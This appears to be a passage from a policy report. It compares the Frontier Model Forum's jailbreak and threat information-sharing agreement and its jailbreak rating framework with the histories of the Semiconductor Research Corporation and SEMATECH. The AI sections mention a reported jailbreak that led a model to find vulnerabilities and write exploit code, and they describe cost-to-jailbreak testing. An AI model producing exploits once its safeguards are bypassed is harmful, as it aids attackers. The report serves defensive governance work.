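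The Forum began by sharing information that was already public. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The agreement also allows members to exchange information in confidence. It took about a year to prepare, while the members' experts and lawyers settled its scope and legal protections.

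| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, models acting on their own |

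Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a flaw doesn't have to tell anyone. Companies are probably most reluctant to share information about capabilities of concern. A developer that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking ability also tells them how good the model is, and perhaps that a release is near. Reporting a jailbreak it has already fixed reveals much less.

Only members can receive information through the agreement. The Forum's founding mandate also included sharing information with governments and other interested parties, but more than a year after the signing it was still exploring how to include government partners. Many developers have separate arrangements with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

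Recipients also face limits on what they can do with the information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, if Google shares a jailbreak with OpenAI, OpenAI can generate similar prompts and train its own model to refuse them. It can also build a test from them or improve its monitoring, but it can't use the weakness in Google's model to win over a customer.

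These limits help keep the exchange within antitrust law. They also make companies more willing to share, since a rival is not allowed to use the information to improve its products. But an engineer who learns how another company's safeguards work can't easily forget it, and the Forum's descriptions of the agreement don't mention audits or penalties for misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of that non-profit's assessment of AI companies, found the details of implementation and use unclear.

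### What members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no figures for how much they shared and doesn't show whether all six members contributed or one or two did most of the sharing.

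The Forum wrote in February that the exchanges had "supported firms' efforts" to improve their models' safety. By May it credited them with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". If true, this would meet the third grade of adoption, in which a consortium's work changes a decision, but the Forum gave no example of an improvement.

The exchanges produced a set of resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The resources include notes on how models should answer these prompts and data for testing the models. The Forum planned to reveal more about the resources later in 2026. No title it had published by the end of July was clearly about them, though it may be sharing them privately with developers because some of its material is too sensitive to release.

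The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This trial does not seem to have begun by the summer. In May the Forum was still "working to expand" the system, and in June *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the published text of Meserole's congressional testimony, described only the six members as parties to the agreement. The Forum's publications through July do not announce a trial. Until it starts, information about a jailbreak that works on both Claude and xAI's Grok can reach Google through the Forum, but not xAI.

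The best public evidence of a particular exchange is a press report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Six weeks earlier the Forum had published a brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, which describes common methods of copying but doesn't mention any exchange among members.

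Sharing information can help companies detect copying. According to the Forum's brief, copying is hard to detect because the same techniques have honest uses. A user who asks a model to explain its reasoning on thousands of science problems may be building a rival model or writing a textbook. If three companies see the same pattern from related accounts, the innocent explanation becomes less likely.

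Distillation is a more awkward case legally. It is a security problem because the copy can lack the original's safeguards, but stopping it also protects the members' sales. Meserole seems aware of this, since he names distillation in a footnote to his testimony as a subject on which clearer legal guidance would be especially valuable.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Amazon researchers allegedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, leading the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The US government responded with export controls on the model. The agreement would have suited this case too, because Amazon and Anthropic are both Forum members and a jailbreak is the Forum's standard example of a vulnerability. It isn't clear whether Amazon reported the problem through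 the Forum, directly to Anthropic or in some other way.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief was mainly about keeping the Forum's channel separate from the reports that governments may require. The Forum distinguished three activities:

- **Information sharing** is continuous and runs in several directions. A developer might tell others about a new kind of jailbreak before anyone has used it to do harm.
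- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, led by the affected company.

If attackers steal part of a model, the developer's security team shuts them out (incident response) and notifies the regulator (incident reporting). It then sends other developers the technical traces that the attackers left (information sharing). The Forum handles only information sharing. Two days after the brief appeared, it told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to the slides for its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

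The Forum advises that laws define a reportable incident precisely, because companies will interpret a vague definition differently and file many useless reports. It also says that deadlines should take into account that a company may not know the cause of an incident when it first reports it, and that governments need people who can act on the reports.

The Forum's advice on less serious events is more contentious. It thinks voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses, and that taking part in a sharing scheme should not accidentally trigger a duty to report. Companies would share less if every candid message could become a regulatory case. But if near misses stay in a private channel among six companies, regulators may learn about a pattern only after somebody is hurt. Other safety-critical industries have had to make the same choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms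 from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine of their reporting systems and treats near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design questions. A regulator could, for instance, require reports of serious incidents and accept voluntary reports of near misses. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in keeping mandatory reporting limited.

### How the jailbreak ratings work

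Companies that exchange jailbreaks need to know which to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats, which covers only jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) likened the framework to CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10 that security teams use to rank software flaws.

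An assessor scores a jailbreak in four categories, and the framework combines the scores into a tiered assessment. The categories closely match those in a draft scale that Anthropic worked on with partners in its cyberdefence programme and had published by early July. The Forum's announcement does not mention Anthropic's draft, so the similarity may come from shared authors or from the subject itself.

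| Forum's category | Anthropic's name for it | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | How many kinds of attack does it work for? |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How little work turns it into a running attack? |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily could an attacker find it? |

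Scope matters because some jailbreaks get only one prohibited answer, while others work on almost any request. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if adding the same text to many different requests, even in unrelated fields, gets prohibited answers.

In Anthropic's draft, the assessor adds up four scores, and the total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

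Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak and reports it privately. For simplicity, each category in this invented example runs from 0 to 4. The Forum's own scores and cut-offs may differ, so the totals below only illustrate the method in Anthropic's draft.

| Category | Reported privately | Posted online a month later | Two years later, when free tools do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
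| Scope | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 7 | 11 | Level 0 |

The jailbreak itself has not changed, but its total first rises from 7 to 11 because any attacker can now find it. Ease of deployment stays at 2 because that score already assumes the attacker knows the method. Two years later, the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can get elsewhere, so it no longer needs urgent repair. Anthropic's draft therefore has a moving baseline, like several members' frontier AI frameworks, and is open to the same risk creep.

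Adding scores can also give odd rankings. A well-known jailbreak that offers an attacker very little might score 1 for gain and 4 in each of the other categories, for a total of 13. A secret one that helps experts do severe damage, but only in one kind of attack and with a lot of effort, might score 4 for gain and 1, 1 and 0 in the others, for a total of 6. Most security teams would worry more about the secret one. Anthropic partly solves this by letting assessors raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough, but this brings back the personal judgment a common scale is supposed to reduce.

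The Forum calls the framework preliminary and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether those ratings match real differences in risk. Agreement between assessors is easier to test, but assessors can agree on ratings that put jailbreaks in the wrong order. The Forum is accepting public comments until December 21, 2026, and will review them with its members before updating the framework.

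Meta was the only member without a statement in the announcement, and the Forum didn't explain why. Meta may not have taken part in the drafting, but that alone wouldn't explain the missing statement, since the statements from Microsoft and OpenAI don't mention contributing either. Meta may just not have supplied a quotation. None of the executives from the other five members committed their company to using the ratings, so for now the framework has reached only the first grade of adoption, public endorsement.

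A common rating is also of limited use if many jailbreaks never reach the companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. However, since July Anthropic has accepted reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

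### Information-sharing centres in banking and cybersecurity

Other industries have exchanged warnings for much longer. American banks set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center in 1999, and sectors such as information technology and electricity have similar centres. Meserole told Congress that the Forum's channel complements these centres and that the centres should learn to handle information about frontier models.

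The banks' centre has thousands of member firms, so a large bank can learn from an attack on a small one. Much of what it distributes is also easy to use. If one bank reports the internet address behind an attack, the others can block it within minutes. Responding to a jailbreak takes more work, because each developer must check whether it affects its own models and then build a defence that doesn't also block legitimate users. Banks can also report anonymously, which is much harder in a group of six, where a description of the affected model may identify the company.

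The law is also clearer for the older centres. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is temporary and needs renewal, gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging technical signs of cyberattacks. That exemption might cover some of what the Forum's members share about attackers, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a warning that a model can help design a pathogen.

### What would show that sharing changed a safeguard

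One well-documented case would be more convincing than any number of messages. It would give the date one company shared a jailbreak and show that the jailbreak worked on another company's model at the time, and that the second company then added a safeguard that stopped it. The Forum could publish the case after the fix without naming the companies or describing the jailbreak.

A comparison could show whether the second company would have fixed the flaw anyway. Outside testers could find 20 jailbreaks of similar severity that work on a member's model, share ten through the Forum, and hold back the rest for a month. If seven of the shared jailbreaks but only two of the others had stopped working by then, sharing would probably account for about five of the repairs. The testers would have to leave out the most dangerous jailbreaks, since holding those back would put people at risk. Researchers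 could also use the planned trial with non-members to measure a company's safeguards before and after it joined.

FAR.AI, one of the Fund's grantees, already collects the kind of data such a study would need. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its tests of four models under identical conditions, which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use.

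Google had been part of the agreement for 16 months by then, so the agreement had not brought its model up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But some of the difference may be due to the models' ages, since Gemini 3.1 was already among the leading models at the start of 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out months later. A company also has to decide how many legitimate requests it is willing to block, and a rival's warning about a jailbreak doesn't make that decision easier.

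## The Semiconductor Research Corporation

American chipmakers founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in January 1982 to fund university research, which is still its main business. The Forum is little more than three years old, so it is too early to tell what its members will do with shared research in the long run.

### Why chipmakers paid universities

The founders were worried about Japan. Khan's doctoral dissertation on the chip industry, *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017), describes a $288 million joint research programme that the Japanese government organised from 1976 to 1980. The companies in it distrusted one another, and Khan thinks it mainly helped Japan's makers of chipmaking equipment. By the mid-1980s, though, Japanese firms held more than 80% of the market for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory.

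American chipmakers first tried lobbying. Five of them formed the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977, but its early campaigns against cheap Japanese chips failed, partly because computer makers liked the low prices. The association then admitted companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which made chips for their own computers. This mixed group probably found it easier to agree on a research fund than on trade barriers, since both buyers and sellers of chips could gain from better ones.

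In 1982 American universities did little research on manufacturing, where the Japanese led. SRC called its programme in that field "Manufacturing Sciences", and its long-time chief scientist, Robert Burger, later explained that it used the word "sciences" to attract academics. Warren points out in *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, a promotional profile, that companies' own laboratories were also becoming very expensive.

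SRC started two years before Congress passed the cooperative research law of 1984, so its members initially lacked that law's protection against triple antitrust damages. Paying professors who could publish their results was probably the safest kind of cooperation open to them. In August 1982 companies also launched the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium with a much larger budget and more publicity than SRC. That consortium slowly faded, and SRC outlived it.

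### Fees and government money

It isn't clear exactly how SRC sets its fees. The fullest account of its methods is *Request for Information on How To Structure Proposed New Program* (2011), its submission to NIST, which was then planning to subsidise industry consortia. SRC explained that each of its programmes had its own fee structure. It advised NIST to let a company's contribution depend on the kind of research and the company's size, so SRC's own fees probably vary in much the same way.

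SRC doesn't start a new programme until enough companies have signed up, typically four. This is a weaker version of the pledge under which no firm pays unless all of them do. It protects the first company from paying alone, though a fifth can still hold back.

At first, members provided all the money. Government money came later and went mostly to research further from the market. In the late 1990s, chipmakers, equipment suppliers and the Defense Department jointly funded the Focus Center Research Program, which paid for research centres at universities. The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative began in the mid-2000s to look for a successor to the silicon transistor. By 2011, companies paid very different shares of the three main programmes, according to SRC. The last column is calculated from those shares.

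| Programme | Expected time to a product | Companies' share | Other money for each company dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Research Collaboration | 3–5 years | Almost all | Close to zero |
| Focus Center Research Program | 5–10 years | 50–60% | $0.67 to $1.00 |
| Nanoelectronics Research Initiative | More than 10 years | 15–30% | $2.33 to $5.67 |

The rest of the money came mostly from the federal government, with some from American states. Companies expect less from research whose results are more than ten years away, so others have to pay a larger share. SRC told NIST that companies probably wouldn't join the long-range programme if it cost them more, and wouldn't take it seriously if it cost them nothing.

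SRC seems to publish cumulative totals more readily than yearly budgets. In an opinion article for The Hill, it said it had supported $2.3 billion of research. That averages about $52 million a year over the 44 years to 2026, or more if the article is several years old. SRC didn't separate company fees from government money in that total, so its members may have paid much less.

The National Academies reported that the semiconductor industry spent $14 billion, or 14% of its sales, on research and development in 2000, which implies sales of $100 billion. SRC's average of $52 million a year is roughly 0.05% of those sales and about 0.4% of the research and development spending. The real ratios could easily be twice or half as high, because the $52 million is an average over decades and SRC's members account for only part of the industry's sales.

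In 2023, SRC invited proposals in five areas, offering $16.5 million in total (Semiconductor Research Corporation, 2023). Its projects usually last three years. If the $16.5 million covered all three years and SRC held a round of the same size every year, it would spend about $16.5 million a year on these areas, because three rounds would be running at once and each would spend a third of its total. That is far below the long-run average, though the calls may have left out programmes that SRC runs with government agencies.

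### From an American club to a global one

SRC initially admitted only US companies. By Khan's count from SRC's own records, the number of full members has fallen since the early 1990s and the number of partial members since the mid-1990s. Mergers and rising costs explain much of the decline. In 2001, 29 companies worldwide made the most advanced chips in their own factories, and by 2015 only eight did.

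SRC had admitted foreign companies by 1999. In 2011 they could still join only the programme closest to the market, which SRC had opened to them because American companies depended on suppliers and partners worldwide. A separate membership class for small businesses didn't last. Small companies wanted research that would help them soon, and neither they nor SRC thought the arrangement was worth its cost.

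In 2026, the trade journalist Mark LaPedus gave a partial list of 16 member companies. Seven have their headquarters in Asia or Europe, including Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, TSMC of Taiwan, and Tokyo Electron, one of the Japanese equipment makers whose rise had alarmed the founders' generation.

SRC now also lets member companies earmark their money for projects of their own choice, which it calls customisation. Khan argues that this has turned part of the consortium into a private contract research organisation. Earmarking probably keeps some companies from leaving, but it weakens the reason for having a consortium, because members then fund what they individually want instead of research they all need.

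### Who chooses the research

Member companies choose the research that SRC funds, and SRC's staff run the process. A board that includes representatives of the members oversees the organisation. Under the board, engineers and scientists from the companies sit on advisory groups that decide how to divide the budget, write the calls for proposals and choose the winning proposals. Each member has one vote, and the groups aim for full agreement. Boise State University's *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, a page for the university's researchers, describes the same division of labour.

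Because each company has one vote, a company that pays a large fee can't simply outvote a smaller one, but it can earmark funds for what it wants.

Every year, the members' engineers judge whether each project still matters to the consortium's goals and is making enough progress. Most projects last three years, so about a third of the portfolio comes up for replacement annually, and the members can change direction without breaking many promises to universities. SRC also asks the executives on its board every year how well the staff are managing. It generally thinks organisations receiving research money should not be members, because of the conflict of interest.

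Government agencies that provide funding can also take part in decisions. In the nanoelectronics programme, NIST helped select research centres and judge their results, much as a company would. The National Science Foundation (NSF) preferred to apply its own criteria to proposals and then agree with SRC on which to fund together. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had a seat on the governing council but no vote.

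The members' control had limits in the early years. In 1983 and 1984 the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association turned down two proposals for larger manufacturing programmes, although SRC's members agreed almost unanimously that manufacturing was SRC's most important task. The industry addressed manufacturing in 1987 through a separate consortium, SEMATECH.

### One project, from need to review

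On April 3, 2023, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) published its *Artificial Intelligence Hardware (AIHW) Call for Research*, which was open to universities in any country. The members of SRC's AI hardware programme had already written a document listing the problems they wanted solved, each with its own code.

By May 1 the professor had to send in a single page that named the codes the idea addressed, explained what the team could do in three years, and disclosed any existing patents that might stop members from using the results. SRC planned to invite the best applicants on June 8 to write full proposals, collect these by July 5, and notify the winners on August 18, about six weeks later, whereas applicants to the Fund waited ten months. SRC gave the most weight to scientific merit, followed by novelty and impact, then by how far the project would widen participation in the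 field.

The contract would start on January 1, 2024 and pay $105,000 a year, including the university's overheads, for up to three years, or $315,000 in total. Renewal depended on a yearly review, which the professor and the students had to attend in person. SRC expected the university to bill at least 90% of each year's money on time. If a lab billed only $80,000 in the first year, SRC would cut its later funding by the unspent $25,000.

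Between reviews, the team had to hold a call every four to eight weeks with industry liaisons, who are engineers from the member companies. The liaisons advise the students, pass results to colleagues who might use them, and sometimes get the university access to samples or equipment. A three-year project would involve at least 19 such calls, so members would know about its problems long before the final paper.

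The university owns any patents that come from its work alone. Every member gets a permanent, non-exclusive licence to use the results without paying royalties. If the project produced a better memory cell, Intel and Samsung could both build it without asking each other, and the university could also license it to a company outside the consortium. SRC pays for a patent application only if the members think it worthwhile. Otherwise, the university can file at its own expense. The researchers can publish their work, but they must send SRC a draft at least 60 days beforehand, mainly to leave time for a patent application.

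These terms limit free-riding without hiding the research. An outside company can read the paper, but it needs a licence for any patent and has missed three years of conversations. SRC warned NIST that the model doesn't suit every industry. In pharmaceuticals and software, for example, SRC said companies often think that even early research is valuable only if one company has it exclusively.

One objection to SRC is that company money narrows what universities study, and Khan gives this some support. In the 1990s SRC reorganised its research to match the chapters of the industry's technology roadmap, a forecast of the problems chipmakers would need to solve, and academics began to cite the roadmap when they applied for money. According to work that Khan cites, including some by Burger, who had little reason to exaggerate, the roadmap pulled academics towards the companies' most pressing short-term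 problems. The Focus Center programme was supposed to correct this by letting professors follow their own interests, but for about ten years it still mostly funded work on conventional silicon chips. SRC can reply that it widened the field at the start, when few academics studied manufacturing, that its researchers can publish what they find, and that many of those in its nanoelectronics programme had never worked with SRC before. This is a good reply for the 1980s and the nanoelectronics work, but a weaker one for the 1990s, when universities were supposed to fill the gap left by companies closing their own basic research laboratories.

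### What members did with the results

SRC's most important contribution may be the students it supports. About two thirds of them take jobs at member companies or in academia when they graduate, and SRC says hiring them is in some sense the most effective way to transfer technology. It claims to have supported more than 11,000 students, about one for every $209,000 of research.

Both figures are SRC's own, and the first combines graduates who went to member companies with those who went to universities. The companies would be getting far more trained engineers for their fees if 50% of graduates went to members and 17% to universities than if the shares were reversed. Big chip companies also naturally employ people with doctorates in chip design, so many of these students would have ended up there without SRC. Comparing them with similar students whose professors had no SRC money would show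 how much difference it made, but SRC's submission to NIST contains no such comparison.

Evidence that members used the research itself is thinner. SRC told NIST that it had traced several commercial technologies, which it didn't name, back to work it had funded, and that the research typically came 10 to 12 years before the product. By 2011 nearly 20 companies had grown out of SRC research, and some of them sold services that members used. These sales are better evidence than a count of papers because members chose to pay for the services. Use is harder to trace under the free licences because there are no royalty records to show which results members have used.

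The SRC community also publishes more than 20% of the world's semiconductor research, according to its article for The Hill. This figure measures only output, and it may include work by SRC-funded professors that SRC didn't pay for.

The technology roadmap is a stronger case. In 1984 SRC set goals for the industry to reach by 1994, including memory chips that could hold 256 megabits. Khan counts these goals among the first joint American roadmaps. The idea grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which guided equipment suppliers as well as researchers. More than a thousand experts updated it every year. The citation for SRC's 2005 National Medal of Technology credited it with the concept and method behind this roadmap. Companies worldwide used the roadmap in their planning, which amounts to the second grade of adoption, written procedure. SRC shares the credit, because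 the industry association took over the American roadmap in 1992 and SRC then followed it like everyone else.

Khan also describes how quickly knowledge can spread between chip companies. IBM spent decades on basic research into copper wiring for chips, and within a few years of its success, companies with no history of such research were using copper too. Khan cites a study by Kwanghui Lim that attributes this spread partly to the industry's collaborative research institutions. The study doesn't isolate SRC's contribution.

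The closest thing to an outside evaluation is Khan's study of the nanoelectronics programme, which drew on interviews, archives and SRC's project records. NIST and the NSF funded the research, and SRC provided support and access. The programme started with several dozen ideas for a new kind of switch to replace the silicon transistor. Company engineers compared them on measures such as speed and energy use, and SRC assured researchers that "benchmarking is being used as a tool, not a weapon". After the first phase, SRC narrowed the list to about ten.

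Khan found that by the end of 2017 nobody inside or outside the programme had come up with a successor, and concluded that the industry's existing institutions might not be up to the job. The result is fairly described, but it is a harsh test of SRC, because the programme was about 12 years old and aimed at products more than ten years away, and government agencies hadn't found a replacement either. An NSF-funded study of the same programme, summarised on the grants database Grantome, suggested more hopefully that such partnerships could help companies with long-term problems, with the acknowledged limitation that it rested on a single case.

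### SRC in 2026

SRC stopped supporting the international roadmap after the 2013 edition and now relies more on government-backed planning. My TechDecisions reported that NIST later chose SRC to lead a new roadmap for microelectronics and advanced packaging (techniques for combining several chips into one unit). In 2023, SRC was already using an interim version to guide its calls for research.

A much larger federal award didn't last. In January 2025 NIST announced $285 million for an SRC subsidiary to run a new institute called SMART USA, with money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The institute was to develop digital twins, virtual copies of chips and factory machines that engineers can experiment on before changing the real ones. Other partners' contributions would have brought the total to more than $1 billion. Purdue University, the lead academic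 partner, said the federal money would arrive over five years, and it expected between $22.5 million and $30 million in the first year.

The Commerce Department cancelled the award in December 2025, less than a year after making it. Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled for Durham-based Smart USA* reports that the department did so "for convenience", a standard term for ending a government agreement without accusing the other side of wrongdoing. The department didn't answer a news outlet's questions about the cancellation.

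In 2026 SRC launched the Semiconductor and Packaging Advanced Research Consortium, starting with 21 university projects and more than $13 million. That is about $620,000 a project, nearly twice as much as an AI hardware contract from 2023, but the whole round is about a twentieth of the cancelled award. The members chose the priorities, as they have since 1982. LaPedus lists DARPA and the NSF as SRC's partners, but it isn't clear whether either is paying for the new projects.

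## SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", as a manufacturing consortium in August 1987. Unlike the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funded professors' research, SEMATECH built its own chip plant. The Defense Department paid about half of its costs for roughly its first eight years.

### Why the Pentagon paid half

Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest chip producer in 1985, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The loss worried the military as well as chipmakers, because American forces relied on better electronics to offset the larger armies of the Soviet Union and its allies. In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that American weapons increasingly depended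 on foreign chips. Many Americans also believed that Japan's joint research programme of the late 1970s had put its companies ahead, and SEMATECH partly followed that example.

The companies went ahead before they knew whether the government would contribute. In September 1987 Congress was still deciding, with the help of the Congressional Budget Office's *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for SEMATECH* (1987). In December it authorised grants of up to $100 million a year, which industry had to match, and in 1993 it extended them. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) says the subsidy lasted eight years, so the government spent about $800 million if it paid the maximum every year.

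SEMATECH's members included Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T. Together they made about 80% of American chip sales, according to Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), an attack on the project by a libertarian magazine. Only American-owned companies could join. In 1988 it turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC, even though NEC had a plant in the United States.

Each member paid 1% of its yearly chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), the best-known study of the consortium, describes this fee structure as one of its most criticised features because it favoured large companies.

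| Yearly chip sales | 1% of sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | $15 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $15 million | 0.3% |

A small company also had to do without any engineers it lent to the consortium. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best staff for a year or more. But a company with $5 billion in sales might not have joined if its dues had been $50 million a year.

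Under SEMATECH's dues rule, no large member paid more than 1% of its chip sales. Dues of about $100 million a year therefore imply combined chip sales of at least roughly $10 billion, so SEMATECH's whole budget was at most about 2% of its members' chip sales.

### Running the consortium

Member companies controlled SEMATECH, a non-profit that could not make chips for sale. Their representatives held every voting seat on the board except one, which belonged to an association of more than 130 equipment and materials suppliers. A DARPA manager attended without a vote. Engineers from the companies sat on the technical boards that set research priorities. According to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study of SEMATECH by the Washington think tank CSIS, the government paid through grants instead of contracts with fixed targets, which left the members free to change the programme. SEMATECH built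 its plant in Austin, Texas. About 220 of its 400 technical staff there were engineers on loan from members for six to 30 months.

### From a model factory to better machines

SEMATECH originally aimed to help American chipmakers regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. Executives from the member companies and their suppliers planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside the consortium, mostly on building and running the plant. Engineers there would demonstrate a complete advanced production line and share what they learned. They would begin with circuit lines 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide and work down to 0.25, so that many more circuits would fit on each chip.

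DARPA had doubts about the plan. Before it released any money in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to provide a detailed operating plan and devote at least 20% of its spending to outside research.

The plan failed mainly because members would have had to share their manufacturing methods. A chip goes through more than a hundred manufacturing steps, many of which engineers master by trial and error, and the exact settings are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. Members had agreed that manufacturing was a common problem for the industry, but not that their own methods were precompetitive. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) attributes the change of direction chiefly to members' reluctance to share process technology that was critical to competing with one another.

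GAO instead emphasises a 1989 internal SEMATECH study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers, low enough to threaten those suppliers' survival. These explanations are compatible, since members needed joint work that did not expose their own methods, and the suppliers needed help. But the study doesn't explain why the consortium had planned so badly at first. American suppliers were already losing ground when SEMATECH began, and GAO faults SEMATECH for not examining their decline sooner.

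SEMATECH quickly shifted spending from its own production lines to projects with equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow cite press figures that put spending on these projects at less than $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. GAO's figure for outside research in 1991 is a little lower, at 48% of the budget. SEMATECH bought $119 million of equipment for experiments on its own lines in 1989 and $45 million the next year. By 1992 it was using only about 60% of its plant's capacity.

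### Why everyone could use the results

Chipmakers can benefit from the same improved machine without sharing secrets with each other. Suppose an etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon, breaks down every 50 hours, and SEMATECH pays its maker to make it run for 200. Intel and Motorola can both buy the improved machine and run their own secret recipes on it, and the maker wants to sell to both.

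Members could also share performance figures without sharing methods. In what SEMATECH called blind benchmarking, each company submitted about 50 measures of its plants' performance and could identify only its own figures. One company discovered that it paid more for electricity than any other member and used the data to negotiate lower rates. This is a small example of the third grade of adoption, a changed decision.

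Some of the secrecy proved unnecessary. Members told GAO that they had often been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems. Through SEMATECH they shared which fixes had worked, and by the early 1990s it held more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing. It also developed common methods for testing new equipment, so suppliers did less customising for each customer.

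SEMATECH first tried to reserve improved machines for its members by barring suppliers from selling products developed with its help to other companies for a year. Non-members and suppliers both objected strongly. The suppliers had the better argument, because machines are expensive to develop and Japan alone bought 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991. A supplier that couldn't sell abroad was unlikely to survive, however good its technology.

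In 1991 SEMATECH replaced the ban with a right for members to order and receive new equipment first, which gave them a lead of about six to nine months. Suppliers could then sell to anybody, including the members' Japanese competitors. SEMATECH also dropped its rule that research results stay exclusive to members for two years before being licensed cheaply to other American firms.

This openness brought back the free-rider problem. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned GAO that companies would have little reason to pay dues if non-members received comparable benefits. A head start of a few months has some value in an industry where products age fast, but it gives companies less reason to join than a year's exclusivity.

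Helping suppliers also meant taking risks on particular companies. SEMATECH's worst investment was in GCA, an American maker of steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon. GCA closed despite receiving $75 million from SEMATECH. Critics took the failure as proof that trying to save American companies made little sense in a global business.

### The members who left

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris Corporation followed a year later. Press reports in early 1994 suggested that AT&T had also reserved the right to leave. Members had to give two years' notice, which prevented sudden gaps in the budget.

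According to Irwin and Klenow, all three companies questioned the new direction. They had joined to develop processes for making more advanced chips, and complained that SEMATECH was now giving cash to equipment companies.

The rule changes may also have mattered. SEMATECH suspended its year of exclusivity only a few months before Micron and LSI Logic announced they would leave. The suspension made the research easier to use, but it also made leaving easier, because a company that left could still buy the same machines and would get them only a few months later than members. None of the three companies that left gave this as its reason, and a company unhappy with the research probably didn't need another reason to leave.

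### What auditors and members reported

GAO reviewed SEMATECH almost from the start. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) reported that both the consortium and the Defense Department were satisfied with DARPA's oversight. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) reported that the consortium was generally satisfied with its progress, but that two projects with important American suppliers were behind schedule.

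In its most thorough review, published in September 1992, GAO concluded that a consortium of government and industry could improve an industry's technology while spending public money properly. It gave much of the credit to the companies' senior executives, who kept track of the projects and intervened when important ones fell behind. At the time, SEMATECH seemed on schedule to show by the end of 1992 that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment.

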